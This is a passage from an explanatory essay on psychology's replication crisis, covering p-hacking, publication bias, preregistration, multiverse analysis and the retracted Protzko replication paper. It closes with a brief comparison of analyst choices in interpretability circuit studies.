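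They also objected to the word "prevalence". John and colleagues had measured how many people had ever engaged in a practice, which is a poor guide to how often they did it. Almost everyone has told a lie, for example, even though most statements are not lies.

Fiedler and Schwarz surveyed 1,138 members of the German Psychological Association and reworded most of the questions. For example, they asked about failing to report measures "that are relevant for a finding". They also asked anyone who admitted to a practice what percentage of their published findings it had affected. 47% admitted that they had at least once claimed to have predicted an unexpected result, but the practice affected an estimated 10% of findings. For rounding down p-values, the figures were 22% and 3.9%. Across all ten practices, the proportion of people who admitted to a practice was about five times the estimated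 proportion of findings it affected.

The second measure is more useful to someone deciding how far to trust a published result. It may not be more accurate, because psychologists had to remember and estimate how often they had done something embarrassing. Some of the new questions also sounded more like accusations. The original question was about collecting more data after checking for significance, while the new version was about doing so "in order to render non-significant results significant". The added wording may have made people less willing to say yes.

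Fiedler and Schwarz are right that researchers can have good reasons for these practices. For example, adding participants is sensible when an effect turns out to be smaller than expected, and some statistical methods allow for it. But the simulation still applies to a researcher who adds them for a good reason and then uses an ordinary test, because the risk of a false positive depends less on her motives than on whether the p-value accounts for her choices.

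### Giving many analysts the same data

If analytic choices matter this much, researchers who analyse the same data independently should get different results, even when they have little reason to prefer one answer. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) tested this by having 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, answer the same question: whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players.

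The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and every referee they had encountered in their careers. Two people who didn't know the research question rated the players' skin tone from photographs. Each team chose its own method, received comments from other teams before seeing their results, and could then revise its analysis.

Twenty teams found that darker-skinned players received significantly more red cards, and nine found no significant relationship. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. The median was 1.31, which means that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest-skinned.

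This range exaggerates the disagreement, because the two highest estimates were extremely imprecise. One had a 95% confidence interval of 0.11 to 78.66. Of the 29 estimates, 24 were between 1.02 and 1.48. The teams agreed less on whether the effect was statistically significant. Two teams estimated an odds ratio of 1.28, but only one of them had a significant result.

Even so, some of the differences were substantial. One team's 95% confidence interval was 1.01 to 1.05, while another's was 1.20 to 1.84. A reader who saw only one of these analyses would not know that the other result was possible, because a confidence interval doesn't include uncertainty about which analysis to use.

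The teams used 21 different sets of covariates, and their statistical models also differed. Silberzahn and colleagues found that the spread in results was not readily explained by the analysts' prior beliefs, their expertise, or the ratings they gave each other's methods.

Some choices were better than others, though. Some teams adjusted for each player's club and league, but the dataset recorded these only at one date, while the red cards came from whole careers. The organisers asked ten teams to rerun their analyses without these covariates and let them decide which version to submit. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, argue that some of the disagreement in studies of this kind comes from three avoidable pitfalls.

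The red-card study also covers only one complicated dataset, so it can't show how much analysts would disagree about a typical study. The SCORE project's reanalyses of 100 studies are better evidence of that, and about a quarter of the reanalyses did not reach the original conclusion.

Brain imaging gives analysts even more to decide, because they have to process raw scans in many steps before they can test anything. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same nine hypotheses and the same dataset from functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. No two teams processed the data in the same way, and the researchers found that this flexibility can substantially affect scientific conclusions.

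The scans came from 108 people making decisions about risk, according to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, which reuses the teams' results. Each hypothesis concerned whether a particular brain region was significantly active in relation to some feature of the task. The organisers had therefore fixed the question, the region and the data, which researchers in an ordinary study can often choose as well.

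Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, who had 70 teams analyze the same data, concluded that researchers need to perform and report more than one analysis of a dataset. A single researcher can do this with multiverse analysis, which means running many defensible analyses and reporting all the results.

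## What did small samples and the preference for positive results add?

Small samples, like flexible analysis, lower the proportion of positive findings that are true. They also make real effects look bigger than they are. If researchers publish mainly their positive results, readers have little chance of noticing either problem.

### How many positive findings are true?

Suppose psychologists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Their studies have 35% power, which is roughly what 20 people per group gives for an effect of d = 0.5. They therefore detect 35 of the 100 real effects. The other 900 hypotheses yield 45 false positives at the usual .05 threshold, so only 35 of the 80 positive findings, or 44%, are true.

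This proportion is known as the positive predictive value, or PPV. If the prior is the proportion of tested hypotheses that are true, and α is the false-positive rate, then

PPV = (power × prior) / (power × prior + α × (1 − prior))

The top line counts the true positives, and the bottom line adds the false ones. The table shows what happens if the psychologists raise their power to 80%, or if they keep their small samples and analyse them flexibly. For flexible analysis it uses an α of 0.31, about the rate Simmons and colleagues found when they simulated researchers leaving three choices open.

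| Studies of 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of them true | True positives | False positives | Positive findings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% power, α = 0.05 | 35 | 45 | 44% |
| 80% power, α = 0.05 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 35% power, α = 0.31 | 35 | 279 | 11% |

The last row holds power fixed for simplicity. In practice, flexible analysis would also detect some real effects that a single test would miss. If it turned the same proportion of negative results into positive ones whether or not the effect was real, there would be about 53 true positives, and 16% of the positive findings would be true.

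*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) made this calculation famous, although others had published earlier versions. Ioannidis, who was writing mainly about medicine, added a term for bias, u, which is the proportion of analyses that researchers report as positive when they should have come out negative. He estimated that a finding from a well-run randomised trial is true about 85% of the time if the treatment had a 50% chance of working. His estimate was about 20% for a well-powered exploratory study in epidemiology, with one true hypothesis for every ten false ones. He concluded that most findings are false in most fields and for most kinds of study.

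### The dispute over the priors

The answer depends heavily on the prior. If 500 of the 1,000 hypotheses were true instead of 100, the psychologists with 35% power would get 175 true positives and 25 false ones, so 88% of their findings would be true.

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, objected that Ioannidis's argument was partly circular. He rated a kind of study as more likely right than wrong only if he had assigned it a prior of at least 50%. They also thought his model made it almost impossible for evidence to overcome a low prior, because it treated every significant result alike, whether p was .04 or .001, and then discounted it for bias.

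If 10% of hypotheses are true and the bias term u is 0.1, a positive finding has at most a 53% chance of being true, even with perfect power and no false positives from chance. In his *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland* (2007), Ioannidis presented this ceiling as a useful feature of the model. He also said his formulas work with any p-value, and that most research outside large randomised trials would probably have a PPV below 50% even without bias, though this last claim depends on the priors.

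Nobody can observe what share of the hypotheses psychologists test are true, so estimates of how many findings are false vary. Schneck (2023), in *Are most published research findings false?*, extracted 487,996 test results from 35,515 psychology papers published between 1975 and 2017. He estimated that 17.7% of the significant results were false positives, assuming that half of the hypotheses were true and that p-hacking caused the surplus of p-values just below .05. He also cites an estimate of 38% to 58%, based on the Open Science Collaboration's replications.

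True findings can easily fail to replicate, so a low replication rate doesn't by itself show that the original findings were false. *Credibility in Social and Personality Psychology* considers a case in which half the hypotheses are true, real effects have d = 0.5, and the original studies have 50% power. With no questionable practices, 91% of the significant findings would be true, but only 58% would be expected to replicate using the Open Science Collaboration's approach. The replication effects would be only about 60% as large as the originals.

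### Why small studies exaggerate

Those effects shrink because a small study can reach significance only if it finds a large effect. With 20 people per group, the test statistic t must exceed about 2.02. Since t = d × √(n/2), the observed effect size d must exceed 2.02 / √10, or about 0.64.

Suppose coffee really helps people remember 0.6 more words, a d of 0.2. A psychologist with 20 people per group will get a significant result only if the gap between her groups is at least 1.9 words. Every significant result therefore overstates the effect at least threefold, even if she is honest and runs a single planned test.

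The table gives the figures for a true effect of 0.2 at three sample sizes. The last column shows the average of the significant results in the right direction.

| People per group | Power | Smallest significant d | Average significant d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9% | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 29% | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| 400 | 81% | 0.14 | 0.22 |

With 400 people per group, most studies reach significance, so the average effect among the significant ones is close to the true effect. Psychologists have rarely had samples that large. Half of the tests in Schneck's data used 48 observations or fewer.

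Exaggerated effects also lead psychologists to plan studies that are too small, a cycle described in *A Systematic Review on the Evolution of Power Analysis Practices*. If a psychologist reads that coffee has an effect of d = 0.8, she will calculate that 26 people per group gives her 80% power. If the true effect is 0.2, she has about 11%. The review found this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, in only 10% of the articles it sampled from 2015 and 2016, and in 30% of those from 2020 and 2021.

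Van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026) argue in *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism* that researchers should stop sorting findings into true and false, because effects are rarely exactly zero and no finite study can distinguish zero from a tiny effect. They analysed 16 datasets covering about 180,000 studies in fields including medicine, economics and psychology. After they adjusted for publication bias, significant results usually had the right direction, but often would not have replicated.

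The coffee study with 20 people per group shows how both can happen. About 95% of its significant results would correctly show that coffee helps, but an exact repeat would reach significance only 9% of the time. A significant result would probably give the right answer to a psychologist who only wants to know whether coffee helps, but it would badly mislead someone deciding whether the benefit is large enough to be worthwhile.

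### Evidence of selective publication

Publication bias is hard to measure directly because there is usually no list of the studies that researchers abandon. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) found an exception in Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences (TESS), a US programme that runs survey experiments on representative samples of Americans for researchers whose proposals pass peer review. They tracked what had happened to 221 of its experiments from 2002 to 2012 by searching for papers and emailing the researchers when they couldn't find one.

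Researchers published about 60% of the experiments with strong results, meaning that the data supported all or most of the hypotheses. They published about 50% of those with mixed results and only 20% of those with null results. They did not write up 65% of the null results. Among the experiments they did write up, the strength of the results had no significant relationship with publication, so most of the selection happened before papers reached an editor.

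Journals may still share the blame. Twenty-six researchers explained in detail why they hadn't written up a null result, and 15 said they thought it had no chance of publication. Nine had given the work a lower priority. The other two had eventually published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

TESS experiments are not typical of psychology, but they make a good test because reviewers had approved every design and the programme required adequate power. Researchers could therefore less easily blame a null result on a bad study. *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, a follow-up on later TESS projects, found that researchers still failed to write up null results, but much less often than in the previous decade.

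Schneck points out that publication bias alone doesn't change the proportion of positive findings that are true. If researchers publish 60% of their positive results, the 35 true and 45 false positives in the earlier example become 21 and 27, and 44% are still true. Publication bias harms readers by hiding the negative results that would have helped them tell which findings to doubt.

For example, suppose ten laboratories test a hypothesis with a 10% prior probability of being true. Each study has 35% power, and only one gets a positive result. A reader who thinks that was the only study should give the hypothesis a 44% chance of being true, while one who knows about all ten should give it about 2.5%.

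### The gap between standard articles and registered reports

In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared standard psychology articles with registered reports, which journals review and accept before the results exist. They examined all 71 registered reports published in psychology by November 2018 and 152 standard articles chosen at random from those containing a phrase such as "test the hypothesis". The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the standard articles and 44% of the registered reports.

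One possible explanation is that registered reports test riskier hypotheses. A researcher who expects a null result has good reason to choose a format that guarantees publication. Many registered reports repeat earlier work, sometimes because somebody doubts it. In *Positive result rates in psychology* (2019), a talk based on an earlier version of the data, Scheel classified 42 of 68 registered reports as containing a replication, and none of the standard articles. But when Scheel and colleagues excluded direct replications, only 50% of the remaining registered reports had positive results.

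Riskier hypotheses might explain part of the remaining gap, and the comparison can't rule this out because researchers chose which format to use. They can't easily explain the 96%, however. If researchers run one test per hypothesis and report every result, the expected proportion of positive results is

power × prior + α × (1 − prior)

Even if every hypothesis is true, the expected success rate can't exceed the studies' power. Psychologists would therefore need to test only true hypotheses, with 96% power, to get a 96% success rate. Schneck found that average power was below 80% unless the true effects were large. If half of the hypotheses are true and power is 80%, the expected success rate is 42.5%, close to the rate in registered reports.

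The 96% figure may be somewhat high for other reasons. Scheel counted partial support as positive in the earlier version, so a hypothesis with several tests could count as positive even if some of them failed. The search phrase may also have picked out an unusual set of articles. *Preregistration in practice* describes two other comparisons. In the first, 79% of studies without preregistration had positive results, compared with 64% of preregistered studies. In the second, the rates were 66% and 48%.

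Success rates within a single article can also be implausibly high. If a psychologist runs four experiments with 60% power each, the chance that all four succeed is only 13%, even if the effect is real. Francis, Tanzman and Matthews (2014), in *Excess Success for Psychology Articles in the Journal Science*, analysed 18 articles that each reported at least four studies. In 15 of them, the experiments succeeded much more often than their effect sizes and sample sizes would predict. This comparison doesn't depend on whether the hypotheses were risky, because it starts from the effects each article reported. It can't show whether the authors left out failed experiments, analysed the data flexibly or made some other mistake.

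### How the problems multiply

We can rewrite the PPV formula as odds. The odds that a positive finding is true are

(prior odds) × (power / α)

In the first example, the prior odds are 100 to 900, and power divided by α is 7, which gives odds of 35 to 45. Cutting power from 80% to 35% divides the odds by about 2.3, and raising α from 0.05 to 0.31 divides them by 6.2, so doing both divides them by about 14.

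Low power also makes flexible analysis more tempting. With 35% power, a psychologist who is right about an effect will still fail to get a significant result about two times in three. She may reasonably believe that the effect is there and look for an analysis that shows it, but the same search will often produce a significant result when there is no effect.

Selective publication then gives researchers a reason to search for positive results. Suppose half of all hypotheses are true, power is 80%, and researchers are three times as likely to publish a positive result as a negative one, which was the ratio for strong and null results in TESS. The share of positive results would rise from 42.5% to 69%. Scheel and colleagues found 96%, so abandoning whole studies at the rate seen in TESS probably isn't enough to explain their figure. Researchers would also have to select results within studies,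 or present hypotheses formed after seeing the results as if they were predictions.

### Why meta-analysis inherits the bias

Combining many small studies can make up for their low power, but only if they are a fair sample of the studies that researchers ran. Suppose laboratories keep testing the coffee effect of d = 0.2 with 20 people per group and publish only significant improvements in recall. They would need to run about 110 studies to publish ten. A meta-analysis of those ten would estimate an effect of about 0.8, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.0. Adding more studies selected in the same way would narrow the interval without bringing the estimate closer to the true effect of 0.2.

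Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020), in *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects*, checked whether this happens with real findings. They compared results for 15 psychological effects that had both a meta-analysis and a large preregistered replication run in many laboratories. On average, the meta-analyses gave effects about three times as large as the replications did. The meta-analytic estimates were still considerably larger after the researchers applied several statistical corrections for publication bias.

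They concluded that the corrections didn't work well enough. Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, replied that this conclusion assumes publication bias caused the whole gap. They noted that effects with larger meta-analytic estimates also tended to be larger in the replications (r = 0.72), so the published studies contained some real information.

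Lewis and colleagues then tried an extreme correction on 13 of the meta-analyses. They threw out every significant result in the expected direction, because publication bias might account for all of them, and averaged the rest. The mean effect fell from d = 0.39 to 0.17, but in 8 of the 13 cases the corrected effect was still larger than the effect in the replication.

This is good evidence that something besides the preference for significant results contributed to the gap, but it isn't conclusive. The method assumes that a non-significant result's chance of publication doesn't depend on the size of the effect found. If researchers are more willing to publish a near miss than a result close to zero, the remaining studies will also exaggerate the effect.

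Lewis and colleagues suggest that some effects may really have been larger in the original studies. One of the 15 findings was that people become more willing to talk to members of another social group after imagining doing so. In the original experiment, non-Muslim British students imagined meeting a British Muslim. In the replication, 34 of 35 sites used Muslims as the other group, although prejudice against Muslims probably varied across the sites' nine countries. Researchers in the meta-analysis's studies had chosen groups to suit their own participants. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is speculative and needs direct testing.

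## Which reforms followed, and have they worked?

Psychologists responded to the crisis by changing how they plan studies, how many people they test, what they share and how they report their analyses. Samples are now much larger, significant results are typically stronger, and a small set of recent findings replicated well. Researchers adopted the reforms at about the same time, and usually voluntarily, so it is harder to tell which reform led to these improvements. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* calls the period a "credibility revolution", but some critics think reformers have promised too much.

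### Preregistration and registered reports

Preregistration targets researcher degrees of freedom. Before collecting data, a researcher deposits her hypothesis and analysis plan in a registry, which timestamps them. She can still depart from the plan, but readers can see that she did by comparing it with the paper. *Preregistration of Psychology Meta Analyses* says that preregistration can help "detect and reduce" bias, but detection depends on someone making that comparison.

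A useful plan is specific. The coffee psychologist might commit to testing 64 people per group, excluding only those who fail a stated check on the instructions, and comparing the average number of words each group recalls on the same day. That leaves one analysis, so her false-positive rate returns to 5%. If she registers only the prediction that coffee will improve memory, she can still choose outcomes, sample sizes and exclusions after seeing the data, and her false-positive rate may be several times higher.

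The psychologist Alison Ledgerwood argued that these two kinds of registration serve different purposes. Registering a prediction makes it possible for a theory to fail, while registering an analysis plan controls false positives. *Reply to Ledgerwood* answered that predictions without analysis plans are "inert". If the coffee psychologist hasn't said what would count as an improvement in memory, she can probably find a result that fits her prediction.

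Evidence from economics supports the emphasis on plans. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur et al., 2024) compared test results from randomised trials in leading economics journals. Preregistered trials as a whole did not differ meaningfully from the others, but those with a complete analysis plan showed less p-hacking. Economists chose whether to write a detailed plan, so the difference may be partly because more careful researchers write better plans.

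A registered report also targets publication bias. The researcher submits her introduction, methods and analysis plan to a journal before she has any results. Reviewers can ask for a larger sample or a better control group while she can still change the design. If they approve, the journal promises to publish the article whatever she finds, provided she follows the plan. After she collects the data, reviewers check that she kept to the plan and that the results support her conclusions.

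Registered reports remove most of the reward for a positive result. This probably helps explain why Scheel and colleagues found far fewer positive results in them than in standard articles.

### Do researchers follow their plans?

Researchers often deviate from their preregistered plans, and they don't always tell the reader. *Three Surprises From Attempting To Replicate Recent Studies in Top Psychology Journals* covers the first 12 reports from Transparent Replications, a project run by the organisation Clearer Thinking. Seven of the studies were preregistered, and five of those had undisclosed deviations from the plan. One had minor deviations in its rules for excluding participants, two had moderate deviations, and two had major ones.

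Seven studies are too few to estimate how common this is, but they show that readers can't tell from the word "preregistered" how many choices the researcher left open or made later.

Some deviations from a plan are sensible. If the laboratory closes when the coffee psychologist has tested 50 people per group instead of the planned 64, she should analyse the data she has and explain what happened. Readers can then judge whether she might have stopped because the result looked good. If she says nothing, they will assume she always planned to test 50.

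Researchers can also register a study and never make the registration public. Suppose the coffee psychologist privately registers five experiments, then releases only the plan for the one that worked. That experiment would look like a successful prediction, and readers wouldn't know about the other four. A public registry helps with publication bias only if people can see the registrations for abandoned studies.

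### Larger samples

Bigger samples raise statistical power and reduce the exaggeration of effect sizes that comes from publishing only significant results. When one laboratory can't recruit enough people, several can run the same protocol and combine their data, as in *Many Labs 2*. A multi-site study also shows whether the effect varies from place to place.

Psychologists now test more people per study. In *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*, published by the Association for Psychological Science, Bogdan reports that the median sample in social psychology was around 80 to 100 for much of 2004 to 2014 and has since risen to about 250. In cognitive, developmental and clinical psychology, samples are 50% to 100% larger than a decade ago.

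The benefit of a larger sample depends on the size of the effect. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, increasing the total sample from 90 to 250 people raises the power to detect d = 0.4 from about 47% to 88%. For d = 0.2, it raises power only from about 15% to 35%. The typical replication effect in SCORE's psychology papers was close to d = 0.2, so studies with 250 people would still miss many real effects.

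Larger samples should also change the p-values that psychologists publish. Bogdan (2025), in *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?*, examined 240,355 empirical articles published from 2004 to 2024 and calculated what share of each article's significant p-values were weak, meaning at least .01 but below .05.

This share is informative because it depends on power. If there is no effect, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 80% of the significant ones will be weak. If the effect is real, about 55% will be weak at 35% power and about 26% at 80% power. P-hacking tends to push the share up, because a researcher who stops searching once p falls below .05 often ends up just below it.

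Bogdan found that the typical study in every subdiscipline had begun reporting markedly stronger p-values. Leading journals used to publish somewhat weaker results than other journals, but now publish stronger ones. Articles with stronger results also receive more citations.

The trend is encouraging, but p-values alone can't show why it happened. Larger samples would produce it even if researchers p-hacked as much as before. A move towards topics that are easier to study would also strengthen p-values, since questionnaire studies of personality usually give stronger results than memory experiments. Bogdan also found that researchers at the highest-ranked universities tend to publish the weakest p-values. Their preference for expensive, laborious and subtle topics might explain about two-thirds of that pattern, judging by the words in their articles.

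Good work can produce a weak p-value. A memory researcher, for example, may need people to return on another day and complete many trials, so each participant takes more time and money. If journals rewarded only strong p-values, she would have a reason to study something easier.

### Open data and code

Sharing data and code lets other people check for mistakes and try different analyses. Critics can find some mistakes without the data. If a paper reports a test statistic and the sample size, a program can recalculate the p-value and compare it with the printed one. *Lessons from Psychology's Replication Crisis*, a presentation by Simine Vazire, a psychologist who studies research methods, cites a check of this kind on articles published in eight top psychology journals between 1985 and 2013. One in eight articles contained a "gross inconsistency", usually an error that makes a non-significant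 result look significant or the reverse.

A program like this can't check whether the researcher scored the memory test correctly or excluded the right participants. Checking that requires the data and preferably the code. Most researchers in the period SCORE studied had not shared theirs, and Miske and colleagues were far more successful at reproducing results when they had both.

Miske and colleagues also found higher reproducibility in papers from journals that required data sharing. Differences between fields might explain part of this gap, since results from political science and economics were easier to reproduce than those from other fields. In the University of Stirling's *Landmark study shows data sharing key to reproducibility*, one of the researchers said only that sharing "might facilitate reproducibility".

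Researchers also have to decide which data to share. The coffee psychologist could post a spreadsheet with one memory score per person, or she could post every answer sheet. With only the spreadsheet, a colleague can confirm that the groups differ by 1.8 words, but he can't check how she marked misspelled words or whether she was right to exclude someone who left early. Researchers make choices like these before they have a final dataset, and they can make p-hacking possible.

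### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

Preregistration limits a researcher's choice of analyses, but her plan may still be one of many reasonable ones. Multiverse analysis addresses this by running all the defensible combinations of choices and reporting every result.

Steegen and colleagues (2016) introduced the term "multiverse analysis" in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They reanalysed data from Durante and colleagues, who had reported that women's religious and political attitudes varied with the menstrual cycle. Researchers in this area have to decide which days count as fertile, how to estimate them, whom to exclude and who counts as single. In the reanalysis, the results depended heavily on these choices.

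To see how the method works, suppose the coffee psychologist tested recall on the same day and again a week later. Suppose also that she could reasonably exclude nobody, two people who misunderstood the instructions, or ten heavy coffee drinkers. Combining the two outcomes with the three exclusion rules gives six specifications.

| Outcome | People excluded | Effect (d) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
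| Same day | Nobody | 0.60 | .04 |
| Same day | Two who misunderstood | 0.52 | .08 |
| Same day | Ten heavy coffee drinkers | 0.45 | .16 |
| A week later | Two who misunderstood | 0.35 | .23 |
| A week later | Nobody | 0.30 | .29 |
| A week later | Ten heavy coffee drinkers | 0.20 | .53 |

If she reported only the top row, readers would see a significant effect of 0.6. The full table shows that every estimate favours coffee, but the median is 0.40 and only one of the six is significant. It also shows that the delay matters more than the exclusions.

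In *Specification curve analysis* (2020), Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson proposed a way to present and test such results. The researcher lists the specifications that are valid, fit the hypothesis and don't duplicate each other. She then plots the estimates in order of size, with marks underneath showing which choices produced each one.

To test all six analyses together, she can randomly shuffle the "coffee" and "decaf" labels among her participants and rerun them. Shuffling removes any real connection between the drink and memory. If she does this thousands of times and the median effect is at least 0.40 in 15% of the shuffled datasets, her overall p-value is .15. The test accounts for the overlap between the analyses because she runs all six on the same shuffled data each time.

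The result of a multiverse analysis still depends on which specifications the researcher includes. She could hide an effect by adding many poor analyses that fail to detect it, or support one by leaving out analyses that don't show it. In the red-card study, some teams adjusted for a player's current club even though the cards came from his whole career. Adding dozens of variations on that mistake would enlarge the multiverse without making it more informative.

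### Do recent findings replicate better?

Bogdan's p-values are indirect evidence, but Clearer Thinking's project repeated recent studies from leading journals. Of its first 12 replications, 10 (83%) completely or mostly succeeded. Psychologists surveyed for the project had predicted that 55% would.

With so few studies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 98%. The team's selection method also favours successful replications. *What's the next frontier for improving psychological research?*, an article by the project's director, explains that the team chooses papers at random from five influential journals but includes only studies it can run online with adults. Researchers can recruit large online samples cheaply, so these studies may replicate more often than experiments with infants or brain scanners. The 83% is therefore hard to compare with SCORE's 49%, which comes from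 a much wider range of journals and methods.

Transparent Replications also reports finding no clear case in which substantial p-hacking had affected a result. It attributes one of the two failures to low power and the other to a peculiarity of the original sample. It calculates that if p-hacking had affected 40% of the papers, the chance of finding no cases would be about 0.5%.

That calculation is less convincing than the replication results. It depends on the team recognising p-hacking when it occurs. The 40% figure comes from older replication failures. The team thinks p-hacking caused most of them, but low power and selective publication also cause failures.

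### A retraction over preregistration

In 2023, the best evidence for the reforms seemed to come from a paper by Protzko and colleagues, *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*. Four laboratories each put forward four new findings from their pilot studies. Each laboratory retested each of its findings with about 1,500 people or more, and then all four ran replications of similar size. They preregistered these studies and shared their materials.

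Of the 64 replications, 55 (86%) succeeded, and when one laboratory repeated another's finding, the effect averaged 97% of its original size. Protzko and colleagues concluded that this "justifies confidence in rigour-enhancing methods". *The reforms are working*, a post by the Center for Open Science, presented the paper as a proof of concept. The organisation's director, Brian Nosek, co-wrote the paper, as did Leif Nelson, who had also co-written *False-Positive Psychology*.

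The paper stated that the team had preregistered all its analyses, including those for the project as a whole, but readers who looked for the plan had trouble finding it. In the blog post *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (November 2023), the critic Joe Bak-Coleman wrote that he had asked the authors a week earlier and that they could not yet say whether the analyses matched a preregistration.

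Bak-Coleman and Devezer (2024), in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, argued that the project originally set out to test the "decline effect", the tendency of findings to shrink as researchers keep studying them. One of the project's researchers had suggested that the act of studying a phenomenon might cause the decline, an idea that would challenge ordinary physics. The project found no support for it. The published article focused instead on replicability, using measures and analyses that the team had not preregistered, and put most of the planned tests of the decline effect in a supplement.

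Nosek had described these origins openly in *the decline effect*, another Center for Open Science post. The idea came from a 2012 meeting where researchers who study extrasensory perception said their promising results on precognition seemed to vanish when they repeated the experiments. Nosek and his colleagues wanted to know whether effects would still decline if they ruled out ordinary causes such as p-hacking and publication bias.

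*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper on 24 September 2024. *An own-goal in replication science* (2024) quotes the retraction notice, which cited the lack of preregistration for the main analyses and three problems that preregistration is meant to prevent: misstated hypotheses, incomplete reporting, and "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data".

In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, Jessica Hullman (2024) described reviewing the case for the journal. She found the paper inconsistent about which studies counted as the original discoveries. For instance, 3 of the 16 findings had failed their first large test, but 8 of the 12 replications of those findings still counted as successes.

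The authors contested at least some of the criticisms. According to a page from the Australian university UNSW, some of them posted a historical summary of the paper, and the journal had invited them to revise and resubmit it. Comments under Hullman's post suggest that the authors called the episode an "embarrassing mistake" and said they were also interested in learning more about the pilot studies. One of the critics replied there that this misrepresented the retraction, and that the editors had only left open the possibility of a new paper, probably about the decline effect.

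Gelman didn't oppose the retraction but thought the journal had held this paper to a higher standard than most. Many published papers have unsupported causal claims and missing preregistrations, and journals rarely retract them. Another commenter pointed out that reviewers had raised many of the problems before publication but that the journal accepted the paper anyway.

Even if correctly reported, the study could not have shown that the reforms caused the high replication rate, because all four laboratories used all the practices and there was no comparison group. Sample size alone might explain much of the result. The average effect was about d = 0.27, and a study with 750 people in each of two groups has more than 99% power to detect an effect of that size, with or without preregistration.

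### Can preregistration help if the theory is weak?

Some critics think reformers give preregistration too much importance, even when researchers do it properly. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020), Szollosi and colleagues argued that a statistical test is useful only if its hypothesis follows from the theory, a connection that preregistration can't create.

Suppose a psychologist believes that coffee affects memory by making people more alert. She can explain better recall by saying that alertness helps, and worse recall by saying that her participants were too alert. Preregistering a prediction that coffee improves recall would protect her from a false positive, but it wouldn't make her theory any easier to test, because the theory would survive either result.

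Poor measurement causes a similar problem. If coffee makes people write faster and the memory test has a time limit, the coffee group may write down more words without remembering more. A researcher could preregister this study, share the data and replicate the result many times, and still wrongly conclude that coffee improves memory.

*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (Devezer et al., 2021) argued that preregistration is unnecessary for valid statistical inference. A researcher who tests five outcomes can use a stricter significance threshold, and one who wants to explore can search half of her data and test what she finds on the other half. Devezer and colleagues wanted reformers to state their claims about such methods precisely and prove them before recommending policies.

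Defenders of preregistration can accept most of this criticism. They usually answer, in Gelman's summary, that preregistration is a tool for specific problems and that nobody intended it to fix science by itself. The Center for Open Science said in its post on the Protzko paper that a highly replicable finding could still be trivial, or wrong because of a confounding variable. Preregistration also gives readers evidence they can't get from a valid analysis alone, such as a timestamped plan that supports a researcher's claim to have tested only five outcomes.

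Gelman thinks the main benefit of preregistration may be that it discourages researchers from running bad studies, by making it harder to get impressive results from them. But he worries that people have promoted the reforms as a way to produce solid science without rethinking theory and measurement. Hullman had assumed that the reforms did some good, but after the Protzko case she came to see this kind of advocacy as unhelpful.

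Clearer Thinking's results give the critics some support. Although most of the studies replicated, 8 of the 12 papers contained errors or imprecise descriptions, and 3 of those had major problems. Seven papers exaggerated the importance of their findings at least somewhat, for example by generalising too far or ignoring other explanations. The sample is small and the ratings are partly subjective, but a field could clearly reduce false positives and still publish many misleading papers.

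### Voluntary and compulsory transparency

Vazire thinks journals should require transparency, because if it is optional, "incentives will always favor those who opt out". For example, if two researchers make the same mistake but only one shares her data, a critic can find her error while the other researcher's paper still looks sound. An employer would probably prefer the researcher who kept his data private. Requiring both to share their data would remove this undeserved advantage.

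Vazire also warns that transparency does not guarantee credibility, since somebody has to examine what researchers share. In the Protzko case, for example, the project's files were available online, but critics had to search through them to discover that the paper's account was wrong.

*Psychological Science* has started to do some of this checking before publication. According to Transparent Replications, the journal's staff compare each paper with its preregistration, report at the end of the article whether they found any deviations, and list them in a supplementary table. For many papers, they also reproduce the statistical results. Clearer Thinking believes reproducing the results would have caught at least two of the three serious cases of error in its sample.

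## How much do interpretability findings depend on the analyst's choices?

Interpretability researchers can test how much their choices matter as psychologists do, by repeating an analysis under different settings. Several have done this with circuit searches and found that the circuits often change a great deal. However, the most striking figures exaggerate the disagreement, partly because they compare very large circuits with very small ones.

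### The choices in a circuit study

Wang and colleagues found their circuit for the Mary and John task largely by hand, but researchers now often automate the search. An algorithm scores every connection (edge) in the network by estimating how much patching it would change the behaviour. The researcher keeps the highest-scoring edges as the circuit, ablates the rest, and measures how well the circuit performs. Mahale varied seven choices in this process, each of which resembles a choice that psychologists make.

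| Choice in a circuit study | What the researcher decides | Similar choice in the coffee experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery objective | Which measure of behaviour the algorithm uses to score edges | Which measure to use when looking for a promising effect |
| Ablation operator | Whether to replace an activation with zero, an average or a value from another sentence | Whether the control group drinks decaf, water or nothing |
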